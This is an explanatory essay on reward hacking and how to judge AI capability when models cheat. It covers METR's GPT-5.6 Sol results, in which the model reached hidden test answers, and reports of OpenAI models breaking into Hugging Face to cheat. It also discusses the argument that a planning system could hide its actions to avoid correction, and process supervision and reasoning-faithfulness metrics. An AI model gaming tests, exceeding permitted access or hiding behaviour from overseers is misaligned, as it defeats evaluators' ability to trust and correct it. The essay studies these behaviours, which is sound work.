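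Task difficulty also makes it hard to tell whether cheating is declining. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found less reward hacking in later reasoning models from Anthropic, but warn that on a fixed set of problems the cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by altering coding tests so that no honest solution could pass, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. Rogero cites another benchmark with the opposite result, so we can't yet say whether ability and cheating rise together.

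There is more direct evidence that rewards can teach the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on a reward they could game, and separately tracked whether they solved the problems. Cheating began as the true success rate levelled off or fell. This fits the idea that gaming the reward replaces real improvement, though models might also start gaming it because they have stopped improving. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that earlier character training, meant to give a model stable rules or values, did not prevent reward hacking once the training environments rewarded it.

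### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at software tasks, but its cheating made the result uncertain by a factor of more than 20. To calculate a model's 50% time horizon, METR records how long people take to do each task, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself might take much less or much more time.

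METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some runs, it obtained information about tests or answers that should have been hidden.

The measured horizon depends on how the tester treats these runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. Three succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and three fail. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the horizon is probably below 16 hours. If the tester drops the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is about 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer.

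METR reported these results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher figures describe tasks much longer than any in the test. Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining runs constrain the estimate so little that its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

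The 11.3-hour figure is within the range of the tasks, but it depends on METR catching the cheating and choosing to count it as failure. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. A different prompt might therefore raise or lower the estimate even if the model's programming ability stayed the same.

If the 11.3-hour figure were reliable, it would measure the length of tasks the model completes within the rules when it behaves as it normally does in METR's setup. This is probably the most useful figure for someone who wants to delegate work and would reject a result obtained by cheating. It measures capability less well, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried.

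Dropping the runs is an attempt to measure what the model can do when it tries, which is how Harding and Sharadin define capability. This works only if the dropped runs are otherwise similar to the rest. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes many that would have failed without cheating. In the made-up example, if the model would have failed all four of those tasks, its honest success rate would be 30%, not 50%. So 71 hours could easily be too high, even apart from its enormous margin of error.

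The figure of over 270 hours would measure the model's ability to get a passing result by any means available in this test. It depends on the flaws in METR's environment, and could be much lower for the same model in an environment with fewer flaws. It is weak evidence of how the model would do on a real project with no hidden answer.

METR believed that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, partly because of the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

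### What a successful cheat is evidence of

Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming a good sign for developers of learning algorithms, because the system has found a new way to meet its objective. They compare it with Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped AlphaGo win its second game against Lee Sedol. They put that move and the overturned block on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. Both solutions were unexpected, but the score matched what people wanted only in Go.

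Some exploits also require considerable skill. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Breaking into another organisation's systems is evidence of hacking ability, even if the tests were meant to measure something else.

The opposing view is that a score obtained by gaming a test doesn't support a claim about the ability named in the test. The CoastRunners program scored 20% higher than human players at a racing game, but it didn't finish races. Gui goes further and denies that current models' search for answers is a sign of intelligence at all. METR's work on o3 offers some support for this, since on one task the model often tried to read answers that didn't exist. METR suspected that the model had learned this habit in training. But sometimes the only way to find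 out whether an answer exists is to look, so searching once isn't necessarily foolish.

These views can both be right about the same run because they concern different abilities. An exploit is better evidence of problem-solving the harder it was to find. Random changes and selection were enough to produce the empty list, so that trick is poor evidence of skill. A model that repeats a routine from training shows little more than memory. The evidence is much stronger if the model finds and uses an unfamiliar flaw in an environment unlike those in its training.

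Cheating is stronger evidence that a system lacks the named ability if the system cheats mainly on problems it can't solve honestly. Suppose a model is equally likely to be able or unable to solve a problem honestly. If it cheats 20% of the time when able and 80% when unable, seeing it cheat lowers the chance that it is able from 50% to 20%. If it cheats equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 50%. Gui's finding that attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems suggests that current models are closer to the first case, but nobody has measured these rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks.

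A more direct test is to close the loophole and run the system again. When researchers corrected the tests for the software-repair program, it eventually produced correct repairs. Its earlier use of the loophole showed only that returning an empty list was easier than making the repair. A score that collapsed and stayed low would have been evidence that the program couldn't do the repair. Passing the corrected tests still doesn't guarantee sound work, because unsound reasoning can produce correct answers.

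In tests of dangerous abilities, cheating can be evidence of the ability being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute gives models hacking tasks with rules about which systems and methods are allowed, and reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its capability estimates. This is right if the question is whether a model can solve the task as set. But a model that gets the answer by breaking into a system outside the permitted area has still shown that it can break into that system. The break-in should count as a success when assessing how much damage the model could do, and as a failure when deciding whether to trust it with authorised security work.

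## What prescribing the method adds and costs

When rewarding results leads a system to cheat or learn a shortcut, its designers can also specify how it should reach those results. The best-known argument against this is an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have often built their knowledge of a task into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and more general methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he concludes that designers should build in only search and learning, which seem to keep improving with more computation, and let these find everything else.

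His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, teams that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams whose statistical methods did much more computation.

The chess example supports him less than he suggests, because engineers hand-wrote most of the rules Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. Its victory shows that knowledge combined with enormous search beats knowledge with little search. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it learned without human games, though its designers still supplied the rules of Go and the search algorithm.

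Four successes chosen in hindsight also can't show how often general methods win. In all four fields it is easy to tell whether a program succeeded, and examples or simulated games are plentiful. DeLong (2025) reprinted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. Faster computers won't shorten the wait for results if a medical treatment takes ten years to show its effect.

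The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's premise about computation within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he wrote that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Sutton's argument can still hold, since it requires only that total computation grow, and a company can buy more chips. But then the computation is no longer nearly free, and Brooks's main complaint is that Sutton ignores the total cost. He noted that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20.

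### Where the human work goes

Brooks also argues that when a network learns from data, the human design work shifts to choosing the network's structure and collecting and labelling the training examples. Convolutional networks recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to, and Brooks thinks that having them learn this from examples would take many times more computation. One such network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light.

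Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few things modern vision networks still build in, so he and Brooks disagree less about the facts than about what kind of knowledge matters. Convolution is useful for any photograph, which makes it more general than a rule about rooks that only helps in chess. Brooks is right that people still put a lot of thought into these systems, but this doesn't refute the narrower claim that detailed knowledge of how to solve a task tends to lose its value.

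In the experiment with small transformers, giving the models the correct attention pattern saved an enormous amount of computation. However, the researchers knew the correct pattern only because they had invented the task.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply the argument to language models. They expect human-written data to run short in mathematics, programming and science. They also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an answer, because a system can't discover a better strategy if the expert doesn't recognise it as better. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an answer's consequences. For example, a system that writes cake recipes should learn from people who ate the cake, not from an expert who read the recipe.

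"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as its main evidence from mathematics. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another hundred million by working with a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that a system can go far beyond its examples when a program can check every result, though AlphaProof still started with human examples.

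Outside mathematics, a measurable consequence may be a poor substitute for what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest that a fitness assistant's reward could be based on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to control such systems, replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the assistant could raise the step count without the user walking, by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker.

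Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such problems and give feedback that corrects the reward, although they concede this guarantees nothing. Byrnes agrees that this works today but argues that it will eventually fail, because a system good enough at planning will foresee the correction and avoid it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. No experiment covered here tests this prediction.

Byrnes accepts that learning from experience can produce superhuman abilities, but he worries about how such a system would treat people. He thinks it is fairly safe to take current language models at face value when they seem kind, because they get most of their behaviour from human text. If he is right, imitating people gives a model a fairly trustworthy kindness that a reward for results would not. Silver and Sutton themselves say that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder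 to interpret, and they expect people to have fewer chances to intervene.

Silver also has a scientific reason for leaving human knowledge out. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying it doesn't answer AI's deepest question, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. This reason doesn't apply to an engineer who only wants a working system.

### Grading the answer or the steps

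Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, is a middle course. Consider a problem that OpenAI used to show how people label steps: a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. A solution might go:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 14.
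5. So x = 14.

An outcome check compares the model's final answer, 14, with the known answer and marks the solution correct. It would do the same if line 4 wrongly said 5x = 6x − 7 but the model still ended with 14. A person labelling the steps would then accept the first three lines and reject the fourth.

Because people can't label every solution, researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labels. A reward model trained on outcomes predicts whether the final answer is right. One trained on steps gives each step a probability of being correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77. If one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

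The two main early comparisons date from before RLVR became common. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems. They counted wrong final answers, and also asked people how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step:

| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
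|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers, plus outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, plus outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the model's final answer was the most common one among 96 attempts. In the other rows, a grader helped choose it.

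Prescribing the method hardly changed how often the answer was right, but it seems to have made the reasoning considerably more reliable. Most of that improvement came from imitating human solutions. Once the model had been trained to imitate them, it made little difference whether its grader was trained on final answers or on steps. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of the grader trained on final answers agreed better with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Perhaps this is because a faulty step is the best available clue that an answer will be wrong.

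The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both raters had to find a fault and rise to 22.8% if one were enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels. They used harder competition problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4, and far more labels, with people labelling about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The graders chose among 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions. The step-trained grader picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained grader and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

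The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They used their large, best step-trained grader in place of human labellers and trained smaller graders on identical sets of solutions. The graders trained on step labels again did better than those trained on outcome labels. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large grader than from an automatic check of the final answer, because the check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

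Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a grader chooses among finished solutions. They did not use the grader to train the model that wrote those solutions, so their result doesn't show that rewarding individual steps would have made the model better at math.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Current models write long reasoning before they answer, and RLVR usually rewards only the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tested whether a reader could check the written reasoning and whether it affects the answer.

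To measure its importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token k and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability the model then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, the score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the start and never changes it. CIR is then 0, because the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.05 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the rest, CIR is about 0.25.

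The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses a separate model. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask this model to work it out twice, once with the question and once from the reasoning alone. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass it with several steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy rose, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

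To test whether the reasoning was needed, the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended up below 0.15, this worked at least as well, with the model that wrote out its reasoning scoring about 5 points lower on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 18 points higher.

A low CIR score doesn't mean that the model can't do the task. The model may work out the answer inside the network, as Claude does with short sums. CIR also penalises useful checking, because a model that finds its answer halfway and then verifies it scores lower than one that reaches its answer only in the last line. Even so, the written steps on these tasks are poor evidence of how the model got its answer. The results come from small models and mostly from puzzles, and may not hold for large models on problems too hard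 to solve without written steps.

Training on a few demonstrations before RLVR greatly improved the results. The team chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR were both close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. They trained the Qwen model to imitate the reasoning without the final answers, then applied RLVR as before. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

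Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures without any demonstrations, and accuracy stayed about the same. These extra rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly do at all, because they contain no information about how to do the tasks.

### What feedback on steps costs

Step labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues collected them for only 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of their data because the labellers disagreed too much or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current grader had rated highly. They estimated from a smaller experiment that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

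Other researchers use no human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by having a model continue from it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step might score 0.75. This costs little, but it has the same weakness as outcome rewards, because a bad step can score well if the model recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck. LeanPRM instead gets its labels from the proof-checking language Lean and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

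A grader trained to judge steps can also make errors that a model learns to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such graders bring back the problem RLVR avoided by checking final answers with a program, and it proposes checking steps with programs too. For the same reason, DeepSeek had avoided using neural graders of reasoning to train R1-Zero. Even an accurate grader can be exploited if it checks only whether each step is correct, since restating the question is always correct but gets no closer to the answer.

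Graders may also fail on problems harder than those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that step-trained graders typically don't generalise to mathematics harder than the standard GSM8K and MATH sets. On these harder problems, they did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. This is a serious drawback because people most need help checking solutions to hard problems.

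The human method may also limit what a system can achieve, as Silver and Sutton argue. The kind of prescription determines how tight the limit is. Training a model only to copy demonstrations does little to push it toward methods its teachers didn't use. Human grading is less limiting, since people can often follow a proof they could never have found. But Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to reject steps that were "incorrect or unreasonable", and a good idea may look unreasonable when it is unfamiliar. A labeller who saw AlphaZero's quiet queen retreat without the analysis behind it might well have marked it down.

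### From R1-Zero to R1

In a single project, DeepSeek went from rewarding results alone to also using demonstrations. R1-Zero solved competition problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language. Next, they trained on a much larger set of examples, many of them correct solutions that the partly trained model had written, and ran another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful answers.

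The finished model's output was much easier to read, and it followed instructions much better. The first demonstrations initially reduced accuracy, though. After them, the model averaged 59.0% on the AIME competition, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Later stages raised its average to 79.8%. The reward for using one language also lowered performance slightly, which DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning readable.

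In mathematics, this prescription gained about two points over R1-Zero. Its main benefit was making the model usable. It also made R1 weaker evidence of what rewards alone can do, a distinction press coverage has sometimes missed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* attributes R1 to "pure reinforcement learning" without human-selected examples of reasoning, which better describes R1-Zero. The article puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Most of the money was therefore spent training the base model to predict text, much of it written by people.

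### Steering what a model learns

Demonstrations and step labels both target what a model writes. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, proposes targeting what changes within the network during training, which it calls "intentional design". The main account is Goodfire's own February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, and the company has an interest in promoting the research programme it describes there.

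In the essay's example, a model trains on text in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, so it gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the proposed change to the weights into parts that researchers can label, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", much as Anthropic's researchers used labelled features to trace Claude's addition. A person or another model could then keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech.

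Deleting the pirate part from each update fails because the network learns it another way. Goodfire reports that other methods have worked in its experiments, but only for fairly simple behaviours. It aims for something between accepting any method that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand, and it denies wanting to write human rules into networks.

The essay also discusses objections it attributes to other researchers, including that a model may learn to fool the detector. If a detector for false statements supplies the reward, training may teach the model to make false statements in a form the detector misses. Goodfire says it avoided this by running the detector on a frozen copy of the model, and that the detector still worked after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but it is the company's own and covers one behaviour.

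A harder objection to answer is that a tool used to shape training can no longer check it independently. Dario Amodei has suggested using interpretability tools for that check, by testing finished models with them. Goodfire proposes using some tools for training and others for testing, but it accepts that this is hypothetical so far and that the most successful tools share assumptions, so they may fail together. Another reason for caution is that developers can't steer computation their tools don't detect, and Anthropic has admitted that its tracing missed part of Claude's.

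### Prescribing, narrowing and checking

"Prescribing the method" covers several practices with quite different drawbacks. A demonstration prescribes a method, because training penalizes the model for departing from it, even if the model's own way is better. Putting the coin in random places in CoinRun only narrows the choice of methods, because the agent still has to work out how to reach the coin. Convolution similarly narrows the choice. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge so that it constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and that how to do this is not at all obvious.

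Feedback on steps can prescribe a method or leave the choice open. If a grader rejects only invalid steps, it rules out bad reasoning and leaves all the good methods available. If it also rejects valid steps because they look strange, it prescribes the methods its labellers already knew. A program that checks formal proofs is the best case because it accepts any valid proof, however odd, but most tasks have no such program.

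Checking a method afterwards doesn't limit what the model can learn. Uesato and colleagues, for example, had people look for faulty steps behind correct answers. Such a check stays informative only while training doesn't reward the model for passing it. When Yu and colleagues added SR to the reward, the model could have raised its score by copying the question into its reasoning. To show that the reasoning had really improved, they had to write a stricter version of the test that removed any restatement of the question.
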